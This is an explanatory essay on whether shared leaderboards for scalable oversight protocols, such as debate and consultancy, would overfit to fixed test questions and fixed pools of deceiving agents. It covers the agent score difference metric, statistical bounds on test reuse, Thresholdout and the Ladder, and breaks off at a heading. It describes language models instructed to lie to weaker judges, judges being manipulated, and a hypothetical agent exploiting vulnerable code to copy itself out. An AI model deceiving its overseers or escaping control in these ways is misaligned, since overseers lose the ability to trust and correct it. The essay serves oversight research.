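# Will shared leaderboards for AI oversight protocols overfit to their fixed tasks and opponents?

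## What an oversight leaderboard measures and what it holds fixed

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, which works only to the extent that the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When a model writes a proof or a large program that its raters cannot follow, a wrong answer with a convincing explanation may earn as much reward as a right one. Researchers have responded with oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures that a weaker judge (a person or a smaller model) uses to evaluate or supervise a stronger AI agent. Some researchers now want to rank these protocols on a common test. It is an open question how long such a ranking would hold on new tasks and against new deceptive agents once designers began to compete on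 it.

The best-known protocol is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI agents defend opposite answers to the same question, and the judge reads both sides and decides. Debate is meant to leave an agent little to gain from lying, because an equally capable opponent can expose the lie. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran three-round debates in which each debater read the transcript so far and added an argument. They compared debate with consultancy, where a single agent argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but no opponent contradicts it. They ran consultancy twice for every question, with the consultant defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once.

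A deceiver is an agent that argues for a false answer or hides bad behaviour. In these experiments it is usually an ordinary language model instructed to defend the wrong side.

### Why researchers want a common score

Debate is one of many proposed oversight protocols. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions prover-verifier games, self-critique and market making in its review of earlier work, and new proposals keep appearing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, arguing that debate rewards agents for persuading the judge, even when they are wrong.

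Each team has tended to build its own test. Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks with 128 questions each, including reading comprehension, mathematics and questions about images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and with a judge who sees only the answer, in a setting that differs from earlier experiments in three stated ways. *FormalJudge* (2026), whose protocol hands part of the judging to a logic solver, uses a fixed collection of deceptive agent transcripts and sixteen judge-agent pairings, all drawn from one family of models. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (November 2026), Yudelson, Oza and colleagues tested whether models can spot sabotaged research code and reported little or no benefit from debate over a lone judge.

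Readers cannot tell from these results whether debate beats the logic solver, because the questions, judges and liars differ. A shared leaderboard would solve this by giving every protocol the same test.

### The 2025 benchmark, step by step

The nearest thing to such a test comes from Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. Their procedure starts from a question with two possible answers, one true and one false. The software tells the agent to defend the true answer, runs the protocol, and records the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. It then runs the protocol again with the agent defending the false answer, and records the probability that the judge gives to the false one. The score is the agent score difference, or ASD:

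ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to the truthful agent's claim and 0.6 to the lying agent's claim. The score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 in natural logarithms. A positive score means that an agent rewarded for the judge's agreement does better by telling the truth. At zero it does equally well by lying, and below zero it does better by lying. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate runs in which the judge reads different things.

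Earlier studies mostly scored a protocol by the judge's accuracy, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show that a protocol can score well on this measure without providing any oversight. In their imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, the agent picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. Current models are mostly truthful when left to choose. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would give the judge an accuracy above 90% and beat many serious protocols. Its ASD, however, is log(1) − log(1), or zero, because the judge gives probability 1 to the agent's answer in both runs.

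Accuracy also makes it hard to choose a baseline. When an experimenter gives the consultant the wrong side on half the questions, debate may beat consultancy mainly because the judge hears both sides of those questions instead of only the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues themselves call this a weak baseline. With ASD, the baseline can be a judge who gets no help, even when the agent has information that the judge lacks. The choice of metric makes no difference when two copies of the same model argue simultaneously. The judge then reads the same transcript whichever side counts as the agent, so ASD carries the same information as the judge's own score.

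The published experiment is small, and its designers call it demonstrative. It used 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the only judge. The five agent set-ups came from three models, two of which played both with and without a calculator. For the results, the team replaced the logarithmic score, which becomes infinite when a judge reports a probability of zero, with one based on squared errors. This score equals twice the difference p(true) − p(false), so it ranges from −2 to 2.

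On this scale, the four variants of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. The judge alone scored 1.24, and a protocol in which it read a single argument from one side, a stand-in for training on human ratings, scored 1.23. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37, which by the formula means the judge believed an honest consultant 14 to 18 percentage points more than a lying one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the chance to ask questions made the judge easier to manipulate. Because the experiment used only one judge model, GPT-4o mini, it is unclear whether consultancy would score as low with other judges.

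The benchmark also produces numbers other than ASD, including the expected agent score, a measure of persuasive skill. It averages the agent's reward over the two answers, weighted by how likely the agent is to defend each. If ASD rises with this score across agents, there is some reason to hope that the protocol will keep rewarding truth as models improve. ASD rose with the score for debate. For consultancy, the slope ranged from −7.2 to 6.8 across four nearly identical variants, a spread that chance could easily produce with five agent set-ups.

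### What stays fixed

To make scores comparable, a leaderboard has to freeze everything except the protocol. In the 2025 experiment the frozen parts were these:

| Part | What the experiment used |
|---|---|
| Questions | 100 GSM8K problems, each with a plausible wrong answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini with a basic prompt |
| Agent models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without a calculator; DeepSeek-V3 without |
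| Deceiver instructions | Prompts telling the agent to argue for its assigned answer, true or not |
| Metric | Average ASD |

The agent models and their instructions together make up the opponent pool, the set of deceivers against which every protocol is scored. This pool is the most artificial part of the setup. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume current models can imitate a misaligned agent reasonably well when told to. There is some reason to doubt this, since Kenton and colleagues point out that developers had already trained the models used in their debates to be honest, which may have made the models poor liars. All the models in the table also date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026.

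Leaderboard designers also choose the metric. An average over questions can be good even when a protocol fails badly on a few of them, and with a very capable agent a single failure might be enough to cause serious harm. For example, one piece of vulnerable code could let the agent copy itself out of its developer's computers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work should examine the worst ASD a protocol allows. Ranking protocols by worst case could produce a different order from ranking them by average, even on the same transcripts.

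### The loop of scoring and revising

The team released its code as a Python package, SOlib, for what it calls "rapid and competitive evaluation". A designer writes a new protocol as a short class, runs it and gets a score. More usefully, the designer can then read the transcripts in which the judge sided with the liar, see what fooled it, rewrite the judge's instructions or add a round of cross-examination, and send in the result as a submission. Choosing later submissions in the light of earlier scores on the same test data is called adaptive reuse. People normally improve anything they can measure this way, but it also fits each new version of the protocol a little more closely to these 100 questions and these particular liars.

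No shared leaderboard of this kind appears to be in active use as of early December 2026. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues presented their benchmark as a poster at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. The software is still available, but no live ranking built on it is publicly known. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

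Two projects at Anthropic come close to the loop, though neither ranks oversight protocols. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weak model's labels. The agents sent predictions to a remote scorer as often as they liked. The scorer returned the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and a fully supervised strong model that a method closes. The agents then revised their methods. Anyone can download the environment, with its datasets and baselines, but it has no participant trying to fool a judge.

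In the other project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents share an internal leaderboard for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy, and hid one benchmark from the agents. They chose those faults partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They classed scalable oversight among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

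There is no record of how repeated use affects an oversight leaderboard, so the evidence has to come from statistical theory and the history of other reused tests.

### Five reasons a ranking may not carry over

If such a leaderboard opened, the protocol that came first might not come first elsewhere. This could happen for any of five reasons, which have different remedies.

Chance is the simplest reason a ranking can mislead. Protocol A may outrank protocol B only because the 100 questions happen to include four on which B's judge makes mistakes. This can happen before anyone has revised a protocol. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) reports a comparison of systems that write reviews of biomedical research, in which 50 held-out tasks were only enough to place the highest-scoring system between first and seventh with confidence.

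Adaptive overfitting is a rise in score on the reused test data that does not appear on fresh data drawn in the same way. A designer might try forty wordings of the judge's instructions, keep the one that scores best, and then find no gain on a hundred new problems from the same source. By keeping the best score, the designer selects partly for chance, and the effect can grow with the number of submissions. Chen and colleagues note a mild form of it in their headline comparison. The winning method was the best of roughly 150, and the maximum of many noisy scores is biased upwards.

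Contamination occurs when test material reaches a model through its training data. A newer judge trained on the GSM8K solutions may pick the right answer whatever the debaters write. This can happen even if no designer does anything wrong, because the questions have been public since 2021.

Distribution shift, a change in the kind of task or opponent, can also lower scores, even where nobody has overfitted. A protocol that leads on school arithmetic, where the judge can redo the sum, may lose its lead on disputes about a long contract. *When does debate help a weak judge?* therefore recommends an audit before using debate to label a new kind of data. The audit checks that the critic can classify answers better than the judge and that the judge uses the criticism as a prompt to verify.

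The last reason is that a protocol's results depend on the opponent pool. A protocol that reliably catches models told to lie may fail against a model that has learned, over thousands of practice debates, what the judge tends to believe. New deceivers are a form of distribution shift, but they need separate treatment because, unlike mathematics problems, they can adapt to the protocol.

We can't tell from a lower score in a new setting which of these is responsible, but changing one part at a time helps. Using new questions of the same type, with the same judge and deceivers, would expose overfitting to the old questions, though chance and contamination could still make the comparison less clear. Using new deceivers on the old questions would test how much scores depend on the opponents.

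### A wrong score and a wrong ranking

Any of the five can make scores wrong without changing the ranking. Suppose three protocols score 1.40, 1.35 and 1.25. If contamination has raised each score by 0.20, the ranking is still correct. If overfitting has raised only the first score, by 0.10, the first protocol is a false winner even though the other two scores are correct. A false winner is an entry that ranks first on the reused data but not on held-out data. The four variants of debate in the 2025 experiment scored within 0.06 of each other, so an error much smaller than 0.10 could reorder them.

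A leaderboard's ranking can also be meaningless even when its scores are sound. SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on 500 real software issues, and people choose models by their displayed rank. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) audits the results and finds that they can no longer rank the top entries, so it groups those entries into tiers instead.

Which error matters more depends on what the leaderboard is used to decide. A research group choosing a protocol to develop further needs a correct ranking, and can tolerate scores that are all too high by a similar amount. A correct ranking is little help to a company deciding whether the leading protocol is good enough to rely on, because the company needs an accurate score against the deceivers the protocol will face in use.

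## How fast a fixed test set can wear out in theory

Statisticians can quantify two of the five reasons, chance and adaptive overfitting. Both depend mainly on n, the number of test questions, and k, the number of submissions. The results below come from research on machine learning competitions and on false findings in science, where a submission is called a query. A score here means the fraction of questions on which the judge reaches the right verdict, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

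### Protocols written before anyone sees a score

Suppose that fifty teams each send in one protocol before the leaderboard opens. Every protocol has a true accuracy, which it would reach on an endless supply of questions of the same kind, and a measured accuracy on the n questions in the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far apart these two are likely to be. For one protocol and n independent questions, the probability of an error larger than e is at most 2 exp(−2ne²). For k protocols, the probability that at least one has such a large error is at most k times that. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this bound:

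P(any of the k scores is off by more than e) ≤ 2k exp(−2ne²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability d and solving for e gives

e = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

With k = 50 and d = 0.05, ln(2k/d) = ln(2,000) ≈ 7.6. On 100 questions, e is √(7.6/200), or 19.5 percentage points. On 5,000 questions, e is 2.8 points, so an organiser can be 95% confident that all fifty scores are within 2.8 points of their true values.

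The number of submissions has little effect on the error in this setting, because k appears inside a logarithm. With 100 questions, going from 50 protocols to 5,000 raises the error only from 19.5 points to 24.7. The number of questions matters much more, but halving the error takes four times as many.

The 2025 benchmark's scale is four times as wide, so e is also four times as large. For fifty protocols on its 100 questions, e is 0.78, far more than the gaps between the benchmark's four variants of debate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it must hold for the noisiest possible scores, and an organiser can get a tighter estimate by comparing two protocols question by question. If two protocols are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the difference between their scores on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. That falls to 3.2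 points if they disagree on only ten questions.

Even then, the leaders can be hard to tell apart. Blum and Hardt compared the highest public entry in a photo-quality competition with the next nine on 8,400 fresh test cases. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a significant difference for only two of the nine.

### The best of fifty identical runs

A judge model's output is usually partly random, so the same protocol can score slightly differently on each run. A designer might run one protocol fifty times on the same questions and report the best result. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of fifty runs is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the reported score would be on average about 4.5 points above the protocol's mean score.

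The gain rises slowly with the number of runs, from 1.5 standard deviations for ten to 3.2 for a thousand. The same arithmetic applies to different methods that are equally good. Among 150 of them, roughly the number that Chen and colleagues compared, the winner would gain about 2.6 standard deviations.

The organiser can easily remove this kind of inflation by running the winning protocol once more, even on the same questions, because the lucky noise won't carry over. But a rerun on the same questions wouldn't detect a protocol that has adapted to them.

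### Submissions that depend on earlier scores

The bound for fifty protocols fails once a designer uses their scores to write a fifty-first. Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the test questions had no influence on the protocol, but the new protocol depends on the earlier scores, which depend on the particular questions in the test.

Blum and Hardt show how much damage this can do with a construction that needs no knowledge of the subject. The test has n questions with two possible answers each, and a participant submits lists of answers:

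1. Toss a coin for every question, and repeat until there are k random lists.
2. Submit all k lists and read their scores.
3. Throw away every list that scored below half.
4. For each question, take the answer that most of the remaining lists give, and submit the result.

With 100 questions, a random list gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If k is 50, around 25 lists score above half, and these average about 54 right. Each of them therefore has about a 54% chance of being right on any one question, and the final list, which takes the majority answer of the 25, scores about 65.5%. It still consists only of coin tosses and would do no better than chance on other questions.

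For k lists and n questions, the gain over 50% is approximately √(k/n)/(π√2). A participant can do better by reversing every answer in the bad lists instead of discarding them, which turns a list that is right on 46% of the questions into one that is right on 54%. All k lists then contribute, and the gain rises to roughly √(k/n)/π. With 50 submissions on 100 questions, this gives an apparent accuracy of about 71%, although the true accuracy is 50%. With 50 submissions on 5,000 questions, discarding the bad lists gives about 52%, and reversing them gives about 53%.

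These gains are about as large as the errors that chance alone could produce for fifty fixed entries. With more submissions, the gains can exceed those errors. On a test of 5,000 questions, the reversing version of the majority vote gains about 14 points from 1,000 submissions, while the error bound for 1,000 fixed entries is 3.3 points.

Blum and Hardt tried their version on a simulated competition with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. They compared two ways of releasing scores. One was the practice of Kaggle, a company that hosts data science competitions, which reported scores to five decimal places. Under Kaggle's rule, the final list's public score moved steadily away from 50% as the number of submissions grew, while its score on the other 8,000 answers stayed at chance.

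Ordinary tuning by an honest designer can have a similar structure to submitting coin tosses. Suppose a designer tries fifty small changes to the judge's instructions, and none of them helps on fresh questions. Each change still shifts some of the judge's verdicts on close questions. About half of the changes will seem to raise the score on the fixed test set, and the designer would naturally combine those into one protocol. The gain would probably be smaller than the formula gives, because changes of wording don't add up as neatly as votes.

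A simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) is closer to normal practice. It used 20,000 cases with random labels and 10,000 variables of pure noise, with the cases split evenly into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept only the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, which seems like a sensible precaution, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations into a classifier. The classifier was more than 63% accurate on the holdout set but only 50% accurate on fresh data.

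### Why two-answer questions are the worst case

Debate experiments usually give the judge two answers to choose between, which makes the leaderboard easier to overfit than a test with many possible answers. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove that with m possible answers per question, an attacker needs at least on the order of m times as many submissions to reach the same bias. They also attacked ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories with 50,000 test images. Even starting from a good model, their best attack gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions.

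Feldman and colleagues suggest reading n as the number of questions whose answers are still in doubt, which might be a small minority on a leaderboard. Suppose every serious protocol gets the same 80 of 100 questions right, and the judge's verdict on the other 20 could go either way. With fifty submissions, the reversing version of the majority vote would get about 18 of those 20 right instead of 10. The total score would rise by 8 points, compared with 21 in the earlier example. But all the differences between protocols come from those 20 questions, so 8 points could easily decide the ranking.

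### How noise makes a test last longer

If an organiser releases exact scores, the possible gain from k submissions on n questions grows like √(k/n). Keeping the gain below a given level a therefore takes about k/a² questions, so twice as many submissions require twice as many questions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that an organiser who adds random noise to every score can use far fewer questions.

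Their proof uses differential privacy, a property computer scientists had developed to protect personal records. An algorithm has this property if changing any one record barely changes the probability of each possible output. On a leaderboard, the records are the test questions. If the released scores would have been almost the same with a different question 37, designers cannot have learned much about that question or fitted their protocols to it. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), a survey of the field, states the general principle that stable algorithms cannot overfit.

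The number of questions then needs to grow only with the square root of k. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the argument goes like this:

- Replacing one question changes an average over n questions by at most 1/n.
- The organiser adds noise of typical size a, which is as much as the desired accuracy permits. The change is then a fraction 1/(na) of the noise, so one score gives very little evidence about any single question.
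- Over k scores, some of the evidence points one way and some the other. It adds up like the steps of a random walk, to about √k/(na) instead of k/(na).
- The bias in later submissions is no larger than about this total. Keeping it below a requires √k/(na) ≤ a, and so n ≥ √k/a².

The last step is a theorem, and *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) proves its sharpest form. With noisy scores, it reduces the number of questions needed to score k submissions to within an error of a from about √k/a^2.5 to about √k/a². At a fixed accuracy, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 takes about 10 times as many questions with noisy scores and about 100 times as many with exact ones. If nobody adapts to the scores, it takes only about 1.6 times as many.

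Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient algorithm can use a sample of n questions to answer much more than n³ adaptive queries accurately. In their proof, an attacker works out the hidden sample one question at a time, using about n² queries for each, built from codes that publishers use to trace pirated copies. Once the attacker knows nearly the whole sample, they can easily write a query on which it is misleading. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, improved the codes and lowered the limit to about n² queries. Answering k queries therefore takes about √k questions, so noisy scores are close to the best that an organiser can do against an arbitrary attacker.

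How the limit depends on the accuracy was less settled when Lyu and Talwar (2024) reviewed it in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*. Earlier authors had proved that √k/a² questions are needed if the answers must match both the sample and the population. If the answers only have to match the population, the proven minimum was √k/a. Lyu and Talwar narrowed this gap but did not close it.

These lower bounds matter less to a leaderboard than the upper bounds do. They assume an attacker who, unlike a designer of debate protocols, knows exactly what population the questions come from and disguises each query with encryption.

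### Counting what designers could have learned

Another way to limit overfitting is to release less information. Dwork and colleagues' paper on holdout reuse gives a bound based on description length, the number of bits needed to write down everything the designer has seen. If the leaderboard has released b bits, there are at most 2^b possible histories of feedback. If the designer always responds to the same history in the same way, each history leads to one next submission. The organiser can therefore treat that submission as one of 2^b entries fixed in advance, and reuse the first formula with 2^b in place of k.

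Suppose a leaderboard tells designers only whether each submission beat the best so far. Fifty such answers allow 2^50 possible histories, which gives an error bound of 6.2 points for the next protocol on 5,000 questions. But most submissions don't set a record, which greatly reduces the count. By the counting method in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which also tests the idea on AI research agents, at most 211,876 histories can lead to the fifth record in a run of fifty submissions. The bound for the protocol that sets that record is 4.0 points on 5,000 questions, not much worse than the 2.8 points for fifty fixed entries. On 100 questions, the bound is still 28 points.

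*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that modify themselves. Its method releases only accept-or-reject decisions and divides the permitted error probability among all possible sequences of those decisions.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues also turned their theory into an algorithm, Thresholdout. It needs two sets of data from the same source. On an oversight leaderboard these would be a public set of practice questions and a hidden holdout. The organiser chooses a threshold, such as 4 points, a noise level and a budget B. For each submission, the software does the following:

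1. It computes the protocol's average score on the practice questions and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, it returns the practice score, which the designer already knew.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with fresh noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With Thresholdout, a designer whose protocol does equally well on the practice questions and the holdout learns only that the two results match. Designers learn more about the holdout only when someone has overfitted the practice questions. Until that has happened B times, every score Thresholdout returns is, with high probability, within a chosen tolerance of the true value. The size of the holdout needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions and, when B is large, with about the square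 root of B. In the simulation with 10,000 noise variables, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting to the holdout.

The constants in the proof are very large, though. For 50 submissions, a budget of 5, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, the published formula requires more than six million hidden questions. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these values for direct use, and their simulation used far less noise than the proof requires. The simulation's results are encouraging, but the proof's guarantee would not cover an organiser who copied its settings.

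### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt noticed that a leaderboard has an easier task than Thresholdout because it needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far, not for every submission. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) offers this as one reason ordinary leaderboards have held up well, and extends the idea to leaderboards with several criteria.

Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps one number for each participant, the best score released so far. The organiser chooses a step size, say 2 points. If a submission beats the participant's best score by more than the step, the Ladder rounds the new score to a multiple of the step and releases it as the new best. Otherwise the Ladder shows the old best again, so the participant doesn't learn how close the attempt came.

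This stops the majority vote from working because random lists rarely beat the best score so far. Each new best score is harder to beat, so k random lists produce only about log k new bests, and the participant has few lists to combine. In the simulated competition with 4,000 counted answers, the Ladder's score for the final list stayed within the range expected by chance.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the released best score stays within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, up to a constant factor, whatever the participant does. Their proof uses a description-length argument: a score between 0 and 1 can rise by a full step only a limited number of times, so there are few possible histories. They also prove that no method can have an error smaller than about √(log(k)/n), even for entries fixed in advance. According to Feldman and colleagues, later work improved the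 power of n from 1/3 to 2/5 by adding noise.

The step size is hard to choose beforehand, so Blum and Hardt offer a second version that sets it automatically. It releases a new score only if that score beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. They tested it on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in the photo-quality competition, and it gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own rule. They suggest that careful researchers may already behave like a Ladder, using a test set only to see whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best and so learning little else from it.

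### What the guarantees are worth on a small test

The error bounds for noisy scores and for the Ladder grow slowly with the number of submissions, k, but they are large even when k is small. With 5,000 questions, 50 submissions and 95% confidence, the Ladder's bound is about 18 points, even with the best choice of step size. With 1,000 submissions, it is 20 or 21 points. With only 100 questions, it is above 70 points, which makes the guarantee useless.

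Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that guarantees of this kind are often no better than those from the simplest precaution, giving every submission its own questions. If an organiser divides 5,000 questions among 50 submissions, each gets 100, and all 50 scores are accurate to within 19.5 points. For the same case, the paper's improved theorem for noisy scores guarantees accuracy only to within about 22 points. Adding noise is the better choice only when both the test and the number of submissions are large.

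In a method called Guess and Check, the organiser guesses a score and a margin of error by any means, and software checks the guess against a separate holdout. Failed guesses widen later margins, while guesses that pass have little effect on them. In experiments, the method beat the worst-case guarantees by orders of magnitude, because ordinary analysts overfit far less than the worst possible attacker.

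A loose guarantee does not prove that a method fails on small tests, but Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues found a real weakness in the Ladder in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016). They organise biomedical competitions, where a data set may contain only a few hundred patients. Their attacker submits a simple model for each variable in turn. The Ladder's score jumps whenever a model sets a record, so the last jump identifies a variable that happens to fit the hidden data. The attacker keeps that variable, tries adding each of the others, and again looks for the last jump.

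Ten rounds of this on simulated data with 1,000 variables and 120 cases, about 40 of them on the leaderboard, brought the leaderboard's mean squared error down to about 0.4. The error on new data should have been close to 1, because the variables had no real connection with the outcome. The ten rounds took nearly 10,000 submissions, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues assumed the organiser would set no limit. They also used an error measure with no upper bound, which Blum and Hardt's guarantee does not cover.

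Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose a remedy, LadderBoot, which adds noise to the released score by averaging it over random resamples of the test cases. With only ten resamples, the attacker could no longer find the jumps reliably. An attacker who submits the same model many times can average out the noise, so they still recommend limiting submissions or rejecting duplicates.

The Ladder can withstand some attacks even when the test is small. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) reports a simulation with 200 test items and 8,000 queries. When the attacker saw every score, the overfitting gap reached 3.24, about twice the permitted 1.64. Under the Ladder the gap was zero, and simply rounding the scores worked as well.

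### Questions against submissions

The table shows, in percentage points, how much a leaderboard that releases exact scores could mislead. The first figure in each cell is the 95% confidence error bound for k protocols fixed in advance. The second is the average gain from the stronger, reversing version of the majority vote, starting from a true accuracy of 50%.

| Submissions (k) | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
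|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 / 10 | 5.5 / 3.2 | 2.4 / 1.4 |
| 50 | 19 / 21 | 6.2 / 7.1 | 2.8 / 3.2 |
| 200 | 21 / 37 | 6.7 / 14 | 3.0 / 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 23 / 49 | 7.3 / 29 | 3.3 / 14 |

For a test of any size, the error that designers can produce by studying the scores overtakes the error from chance at around forty submissions. Below that number, studying the scores can add little to the error from chance. A leaderboard with 100 questions is unreliable either way, because an error of 17 points would be larger than most differences between serious protocols. With 1,000 submissions, the majority vote could recover nearly all of its 100 answers.

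The second set of figures describes deliberate abuse, and real benchmarks have mostly shown much less overfitting. But both sets depend on assumptions that may not hold for an oversight leaderboard.

One assumption is that the questions are independent. Reading-comprehension tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a judge who misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. If 5,000 questions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they carry about as much information as 1,350 independent questions. The arithmetic problems in the 2025 benchmark have a similar weakness, because one model generated all the wrong answers and may have repeated the same kinds of mistake.

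The theory also assumes a fixed population, in which future questions resemble the test questions and nothing else changes. The opponent pool doesn't meet this assumption, because the 2025 benchmark's five agent set-ups were not a random sample from a larger population of deceivers, and future deceivers may be unlike any of them. Even with a random sample, the first formula with n = 5 gives an error of 61 points for a single protocol, and adding questions would not reduce it.

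Finally, k must count every look at the test data, and the designer must see only the released scores. The 2025 benchmark meets neither condition. Designers can run SOlib on their own computers, so nobody knows k. Each transcript they read may also contain thousands of bits about a single question, far more than a score does. The Ladder and Thresholdout would help only if the organiser kept the questions and transcripts on a private server and returned only scores.

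## Why leaderboards with several scores may wear out faster

An organiser who keeps the questions and transcripts private still has to decide which scores to release. The Ladder releases a single number, but an oversight leaderboard would probably need a column for each task and each opponent, plus columns for cost and how much useful work a protocol lets through. Users who weight these columns differently may get different winners, and each additional winner can give designers more information about the hidden test.

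### Every weighting has its own winner

The 2025 benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues already reports three scores: ASD, the slope of ASD against the agent's persuasive skill, and an expected judge score, which reflects both how much of the agent's ability the protocol keeps and whether the agent has reason to use that ability honestly. Simultaneous debate with four turns comes first on ASD and expected judge score. The single-argument protocol has the steepest slope, 12.1, while no variant of debate exceeds 2.0. A user who cares mostly about stronger future models might therefore rank the single-argument protocol first, although this slope, too, rests on only five agent set-ups.

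Counting cost can also change which protocol ranks first. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference on the other two. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message, and a cheaper protocol with one critique and no rebuttals did about as well. That protocol would win under any weighting that counted cost. On the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points, but hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct ones. A user worried about deception would give more weight to wrong acceptances than one worried about losing useful work, who would care more about wrong rejections.

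Reweighting can change an entry's rank a lot. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted by topic 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The model minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics. None of the eight Claude models reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares multi-task benchmarks to elections in which the tasks vote on the models. Across 18 benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks disagreed, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking. This is a problem for an oversight leaderboard, because additional scores are only useful if they sometimes disagree.

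### The weighted leaderboard problem

In September 2026 Youssef Allouah and John Duchi, in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, worked out what the extra winners cost. Their leaderboard has d columns, each containing a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better. A submission's profile is its list of d losses. A weighting is a list of d non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and it turns a profile into a single weighted average. Each round has three steps:

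1. A designer sends in a submission.
2. A user asks for a weighting.
3. The organiser uses a fixed hidden test to estimate the lowest true weighted loss among all submissions so far.

The designer and the user may both use everything released earlier. The organiser succeeds if, with high probability, all k answers are within a chosen error of the truth. If users can ask for only one weighting, this is the problem the Ladder addresses.

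The difficulty depends on how many submissions can take the lead under one weighting or another. Allouah and Duchi call this number the frontier capacity. It is the length of the longest sequence of profiles b₁, b₂, … in which every new profile beats all earlier ones by at least a margin γ under some permitted weighting w:

w · (b_s − b_t) ≥ γ for every earlier profile s

Their example has two columns and three profiles, which arrive in the order shown:

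| Profile | Column 1 | Column 2 | Equal weights | Column 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the second profile beats the first by 0.1. The third profile sets no record with equal weights, but with all the weight on column 2, it beats both others by at least 0.3. So all three profiles take the lead at some point by a margin of 0.1 or more. A Ladder that used only equal weights would have released nothing about the third.

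With one column and a margin of 0.1, frontier capacity is 11, because the best loss can fall from 1 to 0 in at most ten steps of that size. With d columns and a margin of γ, capacity is 1 + d⌊1/γ⌋ if users may look at only one column at a time, so it grows linearly with d. If users may choose any weighting, it grows exponentially with d. The proof places the profiles on a bowl-shaped surface. A flat sheet can touch the bowl from below at any single point, and the sheet's slope gives a weighting under which that point wins. In many dimensions, the bowl has room for exponentially many well-separated points.

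### From log k to √k

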